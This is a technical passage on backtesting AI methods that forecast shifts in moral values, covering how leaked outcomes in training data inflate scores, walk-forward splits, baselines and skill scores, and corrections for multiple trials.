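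Leakage improves forecasts most where values changed most. If a method with no skill repeats the 1996 figure of 27% as its forecast for 2023, it misses by 44 points. The same half-strength leak would reduce its squared error by 1,452 squared points, 54 times the reduction for the 2026 survey. A tester could easily mistake this improvement for skill at predicting major moral changes.

Zhang and Stadie tested their formula by deliberately leaking outcomes into a language model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on the same 95 million tokens, including articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that they removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. When they included no articles about a question, the copies did about equally well on it. A single article stating the outcome lowered the squared error by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

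As the formula predicts, the benefit was larger on questions where the clean copy had larger errors. At the highest dose, it was 13 times as large for the hardest fifth of the questions as for the easiest fifth. The formula overestimated the benefit for the hardest fifth, where the model made less use of the leaked information. The formula also assumes that leaked information never misleads a model, which the experiment did not test.

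### Two ways to measure leakage

To estimate the inflation, the tester needs information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two estimators.

The **jump estimator** estimates leakage from the jump in error at a known cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually over time, while memorization should stop at the cutoff. If the squared error is 0.15 for events just before the cutoff and 0.19 for events just after it, the estimated leakage at that date is 0.04. This assumes that the cutoff is correct and that performance would have changed smoothly without leakage. The estimate doesn't measure how much leakage affected much earlier events. It can also be too low, because people often know roughly how an event will end before it is officially over.

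The **clean-control estimator** uses a second model that could not have memorized any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's error on the same questions rises from 0.19 to 0.22. The control's increase of 0.03 measures the effect of timing. The tested model's increase is 0.06, so the estimated inflation is the remaining 0.03. Adding this to the tested model's pre-cutoff error of 0.14 gives an adjusted error of 0.17.

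The control model can be less accurate overall than the target, but without leakage, the timing of questions must affect both models' performance in the same way. A very weak control may do equally badly at every date, so an ordinary effect of recency on the target's performance may look like leakage. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used a poor control, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the leakage estimate for their main target rose to 0.055. With a better-matched control, they found no significant leakage in that target.

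Comparing GPT-5.5's forecasts with ones that related models had made before the outcomes were known revealed a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff. In the copies with planted leaks, the jump was about twice the leaks' average benefit per question, partly because most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to answer "no" more often and did worse on later questions. A jump therefore indicates leakage but may overstate its size.

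Five other models looked suspicious on the standard check but showed no significant leakage when Zhang and Stadie applied these estimators. This is weak evidence that the models had no leakage, because the comparisons with matched controls could reliably detect inflation only if it was at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. In the planted-leak experiment, 16 articles stating the outcome caused less inflation than that.

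### What changes when the outcome is a value

The jump estimator is hard to use for values because changes in values rarely have a date on which the outcome becomes known. Attitudes to divorce changed over decades, and text from 1912 contains much of the same information as text from 1914, so leakage may cause no visible jump at a cutoff of 1913. If a modern model forecasts past centuries, every scored transition comes before the model's cutoff, so there are no later transitions to compare. The estimator might work for frequent polls on many issues, with each poll's publication date as the outcome date.

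Clean controls are more promising for recent surveys. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models for finance, each trained only on data from before its cutoff. According to Kocur, an earlier family from the same team has yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Pi and colleagues forecast surveys from 2017 and 2018 using models released years after those surveys. Running the same test on a model with a 2012 cutoff would show how much of the forecasts' accuracy remains without later knowledge.

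talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* lists a modern twin of Talkie with the same architecture and training compute, so a tester could compare the two models on the twentieth century. If both receive evidence up to 1930 and the twin forecasts the values of 1960 much better, leakage is one likely reason. But the twin also learned from a different kind of text and may be the better model. To separate leakage from ability, the tester would also need outcomes from after the twin's cutoff.

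The most direct remedy is to use period-trained models for both the stand-in and the AI model under test. He et al. describe the accuracy of their period-trained models as a conservative lower bound. A positive result from such a test is strong evidence that leakage isn't the explanation, but a negative result may only mean that the model was too small or was trained on too little text.

Even a model without later knowledge represents texts rather than people. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 participants predict how either Talkie or a modern model would judge morally contested situations. They warn that interacting with a model like Talkie does not establish what people in 1930 believed. A tester could get some idea of the difference by comparing Talkie's answers with opinion polls from the mid-1930s onward, allowing for the few years between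 1930 and the polls.

Leaked values are also harder to notice than leaked facts. If a model with a 1913 cutoff mentions the Civil Rights Act, later knowledge has clearly leaked in. But if it seems surprisingly tolerant of divorce, the cause could be later text, modern tuning or an unusually liberal selection of books. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss social values from after 1913.

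### A checking procedure

1. **List every model, text and tool with its latest date.** The list should include models that transcribed, translated or selected text, wrote questions, tuned the stand-in or judged its answers. Modern models can sort documents by date more safely than they can rewrite them, because sorting puts no new words into the record.

2. **Try to answer the questions without any history.** The tester can train a simple classifier on the wording of some questions and see whether it predicts which way opinion moved on the others. If it does much better than guessing, the wording probably gives away the answers.

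3. **Audit the text with markers that the cleaning did not use.** These might include later place names, publishers' notices and modern spellings. The tester should also read a random sample and check periodicals and new editions separately. In Kocur's Polish collection, the catalogue's date field failed to flag any of the 13 scans of modern editions. Not every late date is an error, though. One text from 1908 described a loan with repayments until 1968.

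4. **Question the stand-in about facts and values.** The tester should report how often it recalls events from before the cutoff as well as after it, because a model that remembers little will appear clean. For values, experts can compare its answers with real passages from the period, as in the test by Underwood and colleagues.

5. **Give the method a false history.** The tester can reverse the record on some issues, so that support falls where it really rose. A method that relies on this evidence should change its forecast. If it still predicts what really happened, it is probably using later knowledge.

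6. **Plant a leak of known size.** The tester trains one copy of the AI model on later survey results and another on the same documents without the results. A third copy could train on ordinary later text that never mentions a survey, since values can also leak that way. If the other checks can't tell these copies from a clean one, passing them means little.

7. **Run the method again with a clean model.** The tester should report the gains from both runs. If the method beats the baseline only with a modern model, the result doesn't support a claim about prediction. Where no clean model exists for the period, the tester can limit the claim to following values or test prediction on surveys that have not yet taken place.

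## Splitting the record in time order and choosing baselines

The way the tester splits the record can also let in later knowledge. A method that trains on the 17th and 19th centuries and then predicts the 18th has used information from after the period it predicts, even if none of the models involved were trained on modern text. A **walk-forward test** prevents this by moving through the record in order and training only on what came before each forecast.

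### The walk-forward procedure

Suppose a method needs three snapshots and forecasts one century ahead.

1. **Fit.** The tester gives the method the snapshots from the 13th, 14th and 15th centuries.
2. **Freeze.** Nobody changes the method or its settings after this point.
3. **Predict.** The method forecasts the 16th century.
4. **Score.** The tester compares this forecast, and each baseline's forecast, with the actual 16th-century snapshot and records the gain.
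5. **Move on.** The 16th century joins the training record, and the method forecasts the 17th.

By the 21st century, the tester has six gains.

Training on the early centuries and keeping only the last one for scoring would be simpler but not enough, as *Backtesting and Validation*, a chapter from a finance course, explains. Researchers usually know what happened in the final period, and one period gives only one estimate. Holding it out also doesn't correct for the number of methods they tried on the earlier data.

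The tester should report the result of every step, because one lucky period can raise the average. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tests a rule for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The researchers tuned the rule on two years of data and applied it to the next year, and they did this three times. The Sharpe ratios were 2.14, −0.07 and −0.50. Their average is 0.52, but all the profit came from the first year. The best threshold for opening a trade also changed from 1.30 to 2.15 and then to 2.00, so the test covered three somewhat different rules. In a test of changing values, the tester should also list the settings chosen at each step.

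### Expanding and rolling windows

An **expanding window** keeps every earlier snapshot, while a **rolling window** drops the oldest one each time it adds a new one. To forecast the 21st century, an expanding window uses all eight earlier centuries, and a rolling window of three uses only the 18th to the 20th. Economic forecasters often restrict or down-weight old data because economic relationships change (Hirano and Wright, 2018, *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*).

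The cost of a short window is that the method has less to learn from. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, gives an approximate formula for a simple model in which each value depends on the previous one with strength φ. Without a small correction term, the share of variation that the forecasts explain is

R² ≈ φ₁² − (φ₁ − φ₀)² − (1 − φ₀²) / n

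where φ₀ is the strength in the training period, φ₁ is the strength in the test period, and *n* is the number of training observations. The first term is the best possible score. The second is the loss because the process has changed, and the third is the loss from having little data.

Suppose the strength is 0.5 throughout, so the best possible score is 0.25. With three observations, the third term is also 0.25, so the score is zero. With seven, the third term is 0.11 and the score is 0.14. If the older data lower the average strength in the long window to 0.2, its score falls to about 0.02, which is still slightly better than the short window's zero. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula is meant for much larger samples, but they suggest that with so few snapshots, a tester should normally use an expanding window.

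*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) proves a related limit on tests that keep strict time order. The smallest training set and the test periods together can't be longer than the whole record. If the first forecast uses three of nine centuries, at most six are left to test on. No time-ordered scheme can beat an expanding window on both minimum training size and amount of test data, although this result doesn't account for the possibility that old data mislead the method.

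The choice doesn't matter for some methods. For example, a quadratic extrapolation through the last three snapshots gives the same forecast with either window. When the choice does matter, the tester should make it before scoring, because running both windows and reporting the better result counts as two trials.

### Tuning settings and leaving gaps

Suppose a tester runs ten settings through all nine centuries and keeps the one with the best average score. Each forecast used only the past, but the tester chose the setting using the whole record, including the 21st century.

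The tester should therefore choose settings separately inside each past window. *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (2024) does this by training on 1,000 trading days, choosing settings on the next 250, testing on the 250 after that and then moving the window forward. To forecast the 19th century, the tester would compare settings on transitions up to the 18th and use the best one.

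A gap is necessary when an outcome takes time to arrive. Suppose a method learns from pairs of snapshots two centuries apart and has to forecast the 19th century from the 17th. It can learn from the change between the 15th and 17th centuries, but not from the change between the 16th and 18th, because the 18th century hasn't happened yet. In general, a training example that starts at time *s* and has a horizon *H* is usable at time *t* only if

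s + H ≤ t

Removing training examples whose outcomes overlap with the test period is called **purging**. Snapshots can also overlap. If a tester averages polls over five years to reduce noise, the averages for 2018–2022 and 2020–2024 share three years of polls, so a method that forecasts the second average from the first already has some of the data it is supposed to predict. The tester should leave enough time between the training and test snapshots that they share no polls.

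### How many forecasts nine centuries allow

ProgressGym's most complex published method extrapolates two centuries ahead. If it fits a quadratic curve, it needs three snapshots before it can start, so its first forecast uses the 13th to 15th centuries to predict the 17th. The remaining forecasts are for the 18th, 19th, 20th and 21st centuries, which makes five in total. With *N* snapshots, a method that needs *w* snapshots and forecasts *K* ahead gets

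N − w − K + 1

scored forecasts.

These five forecasts overlap. The changes from the 15th to the 17th century and from the 16th to the 18th both include the change from the 16th to the 17th, so one unusual century affects two scores. Only three forecasts cover separate periods: 15th to 17th, 17th to 19th, and 19th to 21st. With three independent gains, the lowest possible p-value in a sign-flip test is 1/8, so even a perfect result could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

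Tuning uses up more of the record. To compare settings on just one past forecast, the tester must wait for the 17th-century outcome. The first scored forecast then starts from the 17th century and predicts the 19th, which leaves three scored forecasts instead of five.

The table shows the number of scored forecasts from nine snapshots. The numbers in parentheses count the forecasts that remain if the tester first uses at least one past forecast for tuning.

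| Method | Snapshots needed | One century ahead | Two centuries ahead | Three centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last snapshot | 1 | 8 (7) | 7 (5) | 6 (3) |
| Straight line | 2 | 7 (6) | 6 (4) | 5 (2) |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 6 (5) | 5 (3) | 4 (1) |

Lengthening the forecast horizon uses up more of the record than making the curve more complex, because it delays both the tuning and the scoring. A tester gets the strongest evidence by forecasting one century ahead with a simple method and fixed settings.

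The tester should score all methods on the same transitions. Otherwise, a straight line's score may rise or fall because of a century that the quadratic curve didn't forecast.

### The case for ignoring time order

**Cross-validation**, the standard method in most of machine learning, may appeal to testers with so few forecasts. It splits the data into several parts and tests on each part in turn after training on all the others. Leaving out one of eight transitions at a time gives eight scores, each from a method trained on the other seven. In a walk-forward test, the first forecasts come from a method trained on very little data.

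Cross-validation also allows more than one path through history. In the **combinatorial purged** version, the tester holds out each combination of a few periods in turn and removes the training data next to them. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) applies this to an investment strategy, dividing the data into ten blocks and holding out eight at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 complete test paths. According to *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025), Arian and colleagues found in a 2024 comparison that this version limited overfitting better than other methods, though walk-forward testing remains the industry standard.

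Holding out two of eight transitions at a time gives 28 splits and seven test paths. These paths can show whether a method's score depends heavily on which centuries it trained on. But all seven cover the same eight transitions, so they don't provide seven times as much evidence as one path would.

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) provide the main theoretical support for cross-validation in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*. They show that ordinary cross-validation is valid for models that forecast a series only from its own past values, provided the models' errors are uncorrelated. They also assume that the process behind the series doesn't change over time.

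Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that some bias generally remains even under these conditions. If a value depends on the previous one, a surprise in one period affects the data for the next. Training a model on the next period therefore gives it information about the surprise it is tested on. The bias disappears as the sample grows, but eight transitions are too few to rely on this. However, *How big problem it is that cross-validation is biased?* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that such bias is often negligible and that accepting a little more of it can make an estimate much less variable.

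Experiments suggest that the best way to split a record depends on whether the process behind it changes. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 testing schemes on 62 real series. They used the first 70% of each series to estimate how large a model's errors would be, then checked the estimate on the rest. Ordinary cross-validation gave the best estimates on average for the 31 series whose statistical properties stayed constant, but was among the worst schemes for the other 31. Across all the series, cross-validation tended to underestimate errors, while schemes that kept time order tended to overestimate them.

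Schnaubelt found much the same with simulated series whose dynamics slowly changed. Randomly shuffled cross-validation usually did worst, and it also did worst on stock data from 1990 to 2015. But with fewer than about 2,000 observations, cross-validation gave the best estimates, because the benefit of more training data outweighed the harm from the changing process.

Schnaubelt's results may not apply to a historical record, although they seem to favor cross-validation because such a record has far fewer than 2,000 snapshots. Even the smallest samples had 250 observations, and the simulated change was gradual. In a test of changing values, the method has to forecast the change itself.

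In a random walk, for example, no real forecast can beat the no-change baseline. But if a method can also train on the snapshot after the missing one, it can average the two neighbors, and its expected squared error will be half the baseline's. The method seems to have great skill, although it has only filled a gap between two known points.

Purging doesn't solve this. If the tester removes one more century on each side, the method can average the snapshots from two centuries before and two centuries after, and its squared error is still half that of a no-change forecast over the same distance.

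In Li's analysis, the possible harm from training on future data depends on how close the data are to the test point, not on how much of the data the method uses. On pure noise, shuffled five-fold cross-validation produced a correlation of 0.32 between forecasts and outcomes. Keeping each fold as one continuous block reduced it to 0.004, even though the method trained on just as much future data. Purging therefore works well when the effects of past events fade quickly. Changes in values don't fade this way, because a society that abolishes slavery usually stays changed.

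The scored forecasts should therefore come from a walk-forward test. Cross-validation can still help with tuning inside each past window. For instance, when the tester forecasts the 20th century, the transitions up to the 19th are all in the past, so leaving them out one at a time leaks no information about the 20th. But cross-validation may favor settings that are good at filling gaps over ones that are good at forecasting.

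Splitting the record in time order doesn't by itself prevent overfitting. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) shows that searching through many settings can produce significant walk-forward results even when nothing is predictable. As a check, Nikolopoulos proposes running the complete workflow, including the search, on data with no signal, such as the simulated random walks described earlier.

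### Four baselines

A method can beat the no-change baseline without forecasting any change in values. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends including simple and trend-based benchmarks so that researchers don't overstate what the models add. A historical backtest needs at least four baselines. The table applies them to a forecast made in 2023 of US support for same-sex marriage in 2026, based on the 1996 and 2023 surveys. Actual support in 2026 was 65%.

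| Baseline | Forecast | Miss | Simple explanation it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71% | 6 points | Values hardly move between snapshots |
| Straight trend | 76% | 11 points | Values keep moving as they did before |
| Average of past snapshots | 49% | 16 points | Most apparent change is noise |
| Unmodified modern model | The model's own answer | Depends on the model | Modern knowledge is enough |

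The average did badly here because opinion really had changed, but it does much better when the changes are noise. Suppose values never change, but each snapshot contains independent measurement error. The no-change baseline's error then combines the measurement errors in the last snapshot and the next one. Averaging eight snapshots removes most of the first error, so the expected squared error is 44% lower than the no-change baseline's. A method that merely smooths the record would therefore show a large gain over the no-change baseline, and only a comparison with the average would show that the gain came from smoothing.

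The trend baseline matters when values drift steadily. A line through the last two snapshots makes a weak baseline because noise in either one can tilt it. A line from the first snapshot to the last is usually steadier. The tester should specify the line in advance.

The fourth baseline is the AI model before the method has updated it. If it scores as well as the updated model, the historical evidence added nothing. This comparison is especially important in PG-Predict, which rewards modern values in every round. Qiu and colleagues used an unmodified Llama 3 as a control when they examined their second set of century models, so a similar control would be easy to add to a backtest.

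ProgressGym's lifelong methods roughly correspond to the no-change baseline, but another method may beat one of them only because it damaged the AI model less during training. The tester should therefore also score the last century's stand-in directly against the next century's, which requires no training.

A method should beat all four baselines. If the tester reports only the baselines the method beat, choosing baselines becomes another way to select a lucky result.

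### A similarity of 0.95 with no skill

If neighboring centuries have a cosine similarity of 0.95, a method that always repeats the last snapshot scores 0.95 at every transition. Over eight transitions it totals 7.6 out of 8, which looks excellent even though the method never predicts any change.

A **skill score** measures how much of the possible improvement over a baseline the method achieved. If *S* is the method's similarity to the next snapshot and *S₀* is the baseline's, then

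skill = (S − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0.

| Method's similarity | Baseline's similarity | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.67 |

The same similarity of 0.95 can therefore mean no skill, considerable skill or a forecast that is worse than useless.

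A method can get a high skill score without forecasting most of the change, because the first small step in the right direction raises the score the most. In the earlier example, the probabilities of following two rules swap from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.9, and the no-change baseline has a similarity of 0.85. A method that forecasts 0.8 and 0.6 has predicted only a quarter of the movement, but its similarity is 0.91 and its skill is 0.42.

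For errors measured in percentage points, the skill is 1 minus the ratio of the method's error to the baseline's. In the same-sex marriage example, the straight line's skill was 1 − 11/6, or −0.83.

Skill scores become unstable when values hardly move. Suppose a method gets 0.97 at a transition where the baseline gets 0.98, and 0.88 where the baseline gets 0.80. Its skill is −0.50 at the first transition and 0.40 at the second, for an average of −0.05. But the method lost only 0.01 at the first and gained 0.08 at the second. It is better to divide the total gain by the total possible gain:

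(−0.01 + 0.08) / (0.02 + 0.20) ≈ 0.32

The tester should report this combined figure alongside the individual gains, and run the sign-flip test on the gains.

Measurement error also prevents a perfect score. If two stand-ins trained separately on the same century have a similarity of only 0.98, no forecast can be expected to score much above 0.98. Replacing the 1 in the formula with 0.98 gives a fairer scale. A method with a similarity of 0.96 and a baseline of 0.95 would then have a skill of 0.33 instead of 0.20. The tester should measure this limit before scoring the method, because a lower limit makes any positive result look better.

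### Holding out cultures and issues

A walk-forward test shows whether a method works at a later time. The tester can also hold out a whole culture or issue to check whether the method works on other people or questions.

When one record is held out, everything that belongs with it has to be held out too. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines* (2026) discusses this problem in engineering, where researchers often cut one sensor recording into many pieces and divide them between the training and test sets. It cites a study of wind-speed forecasts in which the choice between an appropriate and an inappropriate split changed accuracy by 20.5%.

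Moral questionnaires can have the same flaw. ProgressGym's questionnaire includes many variants of the same questions, so a random split would put variants of one question on both sides. A method could then do well on the test questions by recognizing ones it had already seen. The split should at least keep all variants of a question together. A harder test would hold out a whole dimension, such as loyalty or purity, or one of the four groups of dimensions.

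Testing a method on an issue left out of its training would show whether it has learned something general about how values change. If it forecasts well on fairness after training only on other issues, it can't simply have memorized past answers about fairness. It could still be relying on a broad trend that affects all issues, such as secularization, so it should also beat a trend baseline calculated from the training issues.

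Holding out a culture works similarly, but the tester also has to keep time order. Suppose a method trains on surveys from 39 countries up to 2017 and forecasts the 2017 survey in the 40th. If support for same-sex marriage rose in most countries at about the same time, the method can copy that rise from the others. To test forecasting, the method should train only on surveys available before the forecast, whichever country they came from.

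A method may do poorly on a held-out culture because it overfitted to the training cultures or because values change differently there. In either case, the tester should limit the claim to the cultures on which the method works.

ProgressGym's text is mostly English, so it can't be used for this test, but models trained on period texts, like the Polish and classical Chinese ones, could eventually stand in for other cultures. For recent decades, testers can use the World Values Survey.

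Holding out a culture or a group of issues doesn't add independent transitions to the record. The tester should hold out each culture or group of issues in turn and report all the results, because choosing one hold-out after seeing the scores would count as another trial.

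## Correcting for every method and setting that was tried

The eight gains in the earlier example had a p-value of 0.031. If that method was the best of ten, any of the ten could have produced such a result by chance, so the tester has to count the trials and raise the p-value to match.

### What counts as a trial

Every scored configuration counts as a trial, so the number of trials grows quickly. Suppose a team compares two algorithms, each with three learning rates and two prompt wordings, and scores every combination by both cosine similarity and squared error. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 trials. If the team then repeats the analysis without the 13th century because little text survives from it, the total rises to 48. Bailey and López de Prado (2021), in *Finance Is Not Excused*, count 435 versions of a trading rule that specifies only the day of the month to buy and the day to sell.

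Value dimensions also count as trials if the team can choose which ones to emphasize. With 19 independent dimensions and a 5% chance of a false positive on each, a method with no skill has a 62% chance of appearing to succeed on at least one.

A run that crashes before it produces a score doesn't count as a trial, because nobody learns anything from it. A run on simulated histories doesn't count either, because it isn't scored against the real record. Settings that a program chooses automatically inside each past window of a walk-forward test don't add trials, because the whole procedure, including its tuning, gets a single score. But if a researcher sees that score and changes the tuning rule, the new version is another trial.

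Attempts by other groups are harder to count. If a team tests one method that it designed without knowing anyone else's results, its p-value is valid. But a reader who hears only about the most successful of ten such teams still has to correct for all ten. And if the team built on a design that had already done well on the same nine centuries, the earlier trials helped select its method, so they count as well.

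Outsiders usually can't reconstruct these numbers. *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning Methods* (López de Prado and Lewis, 2018) says that finance researchers commonly fail to track or report their trials, for reasons ranging from negligence to fraud. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) calls disclosure of the discarded results the key to the multiple-testing problem. For a backtest, the most useful disclosure is a file with every trial's gain at every transition, because the better corrections need more than the number of trials.

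### Two error rates

Suppose a tester runs *m* tests and declares *R* of them discoveries, of which *V* are false. The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of making any false discovery at all:

FWER = P(V ≥ 1)

The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of discoveries that are false, counting the share as zero if there are no discoveries:

FDR = E[V / R]

If a tester declares 20 discoveries and one is false, only 5% of them are false. A tester controlling the false discovery rate can accept that, but a tester controlling the family-wise rate is trying to avoid any false discoveries.

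Finance researchers disagree about which error rate to use. Harvey and Liu think the family-wise rate suits a space mission, where one faulty part could be catastrophic, but that asset managers can accept some false discoveries as long as the proportion stays low. López de Prado and Lewis reply that investors see only the best strategy out of a huge number, so they can't spread their money over all the discoveries. They compare this to a carmaker building one car that everyone has to ride in.

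For alignment methods, the choice of which error rate to control depends on how the results will be used. If a team recommends its best method to developers, they will all rely on the same result, so the family-wise error rate is appropriate. If the team wants to know which of 19 value dimensions a method might be able to forecast, and will test the promising ones on later surveys, a few false leads do little harm and controlling the false discovery rate is enough.

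### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The **Bonferroni correction** multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. It controls the family-wise rate however the tests are related. If they are independent, the **Šidák correction** gives the exact probability that the best of *m* worthless methods would do as well as the winner:

p_adjusted = 1 − (1 − p)^m

**Holm's method** also controls the family-wise rate. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the smallest by *m*, the next by *m* − 1, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match.

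The **Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** controls the false discovery rate when tests are independent or positively related. It multiplies the *i*-th smallest p-value by *m*/*i*, where *m* is the number of tests. Then, working down from the largest p-value, it lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the adjusted value of the next larger p-value. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works for any relationship between the tests because it also multiplies by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.45 for six tests.

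Harvey and Liu illustrate most of these procedures with six p-values. The table adds the original Benjamini–Hochberg version.

| Original p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0128 | 0.077 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
| 0.0135 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.0496 |
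| 0.045 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| 0.060 | 0.360 | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Without a correction, five of the six results would pass at the 5% level. One passes under Bonferroni, two under Holm, and four under either correction that controls the false discovery rate. Holm never gives a higher adjusted p-value than Bonferroni and offers the same guarantee, so a tester with the full list of p-values has no reason to use Bonferroni. A reader who knows only the winner's p-value and the number of trials can still apply Bonferroni.

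If the eight-gain method was the best of ten, Bonferroni raises its p-value from 0.031 to 0.31. Šidák gives 1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰, or about 0.27. Holm also gives 0.31, because it multiplies the smallest p-value by the full ten. Benjamini–Hochberg gives a lower figure than Bonferroni only if some of the other nine methods also did well. Even with only two independent trials, the Bonferroni-corrected p-value would be 2 × 0.031 = 0.062, which is above 0.05.

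### At most twelve comparisons

Having only eight transitions limits how many methods anyone can compare. A perfect record has a p-value of 1/256, which the Bonferroni correction raises to 12/256 ≈ 0.047 after twelve trials and 13/256 ≈ 0.051 after thirteen, so with thirteen or more trials no method can pass at the 5% level. The Šidák correction, which assumes independent trials, allows one more trial.

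The limit falls quickly as the record gets shorter:

| Transitions | Most trials Bonferroni allows at 5% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51 |
| 8 | 12 |
| 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |

A quadratic curve that forecasts one century ahead has six scored forecasts in ProgressGym, so a team could try three versions of it. The team with 48 trials would get an adjusted p-value of 0.19 for a perfect record.

With seven to twelve trials, a method passes only if it wins at all eight transitions. With six or fewer, it can also pass with one loss, provided that loss is smaller in size than each of its seven wins.

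### How much a similar trial counts

The Bonferroni correction is too strict when trials resemble each other, because it treats each one as adding a full chance of a false positive. Ten runs of the same program with identical results amount to one trial, and a team that changes the learning rate slightly and gets almost the same gains has run barely more than one.

A method from genetics estimates the **effective number of trials** from the correlations between them. Bishop, in *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies*, recommends it for medical trials that measure several outcomes. It uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are numbers that show how far the trials share common patterns. If *N* trials are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is *N* and the rest are 0. The effective number is

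M_eff = 1 + (N − 1) · (1 − Var(λ) / N)

where Var(λ) is the variance of the eigenvalues. When every pair of trials has the same correlation *r*, this simplifies to 1 + (N − 1)(1 − r²). In Bishop's example, six measures with correlations of 0.8 count as 2.8.

The table applies this to ten trials and multiplies the p-value of 0.031 by the result.

| Correlation between trials | Effective number | Adjusted p-value |
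|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.06 |

The ten trials would have to be near-copies, with correlations of about 0.97, for the result to stay below 0.05.

Real trials rarely all have the same correlation. Versions of one algorithm usually behave alike, while different algorithms may not. López de Prado and Lewis therefore sort trials into groups and count the groups. They convert each correlation ρ into a distance,

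d = √(½ · (1 − ρ))

which is 0 for trials that move together perfectly, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Their program tries different numbers of groups and looks for the division in which trials are close to others in their own group and far from the nearest other group. If 24 trials fall into three tight groups, the tester counts about three.

Eight transitions are too few to measure these correlations well. If two trials have a correlation of 0.8 across eight gains, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.96. For ten trials, that range puts the effective number anywhere from below 2 to above 9. Averaging over many pairs helps only partly, because every pair uses the same eight transitions. A tester who claims a low effective number should have other evidence for it, such as high correlations between the same methods on thousands of simulated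 histories, and should also report the plain Bonferroni figure.

### Tests on the maximum

A more direct approach is to ask how high the best score would be if none of the methods had any skill. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, developed this into a test for economic forecasts. Its null hypothesis is that even the best method is no better than the baseline. If ḡₖ is the mean gain of method *k* over *n* periods, the test statistic is

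V = maxₖ √n · ḡₖ

The tester compares V with the maxima that would arise by chance, keeping the relationships between the methods intact. The sign-flip test can do this for a short record. Suppose a team tried method A from the eight-gain example, a variant of it called B, and a third method, C, that works differently.

| Transition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
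| 3 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 7 | −1 | −2 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 12 |

The tester flips whole rows, so if transition 5 changes sign, it changes for all three methods at once. Methods that rise and fall together in the real record therefore also do so in the flipped ones. For each of the 256 sign combinations, the tester takes the highest of the three totals, then counts how many of these are at least 20, the highest total in the real record.

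A reaches 20 in eight of the 256 combinations, as before. B reaches 20 in only four, and A reaches it in all of those too, so adding B leaves the count at eight and the p-value at 0.031. Bonferroni would have doubled the p-value. C also reaches 20 in eight combinations, but none of them overlap with A's. All three methods together therefore give 16/256, or 0.063, compared with 0.094 under Bonferroni. In effect, the team made two trials, and the tester could work this out without estimating a correlation.

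Like White's test, this version has the weakness that including a very poor method can raise the p-value. Suppose the team also tried a fourth method, which lost 9 at every transition, so nobody would have chosen it. When enough rows change sign, its large losses become large gains, and it reaches 20 in 37 combinations of its own. The p-value rises to 53/256, or 0.21. Hansen's test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each method's mean gain by its standard error, so that methods with highly variable gains don't dominate the maximum, and by largely ignoring methods that did clearly worse than the baseline. A tester who wants to exclude hopeless methods should set the rule for doing so in advance.

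Romano and Wolf extended the approach to find every method that beats the baseline. Their procedure tests the maximum, removes any methods that pass and repeats the test on the rest, much as Holm's method works through a list of p-values. If the team had tried only A and B, A would pass with a p-value of 0.031. The procedure would then test B alone, and B would pass with the same p-value.

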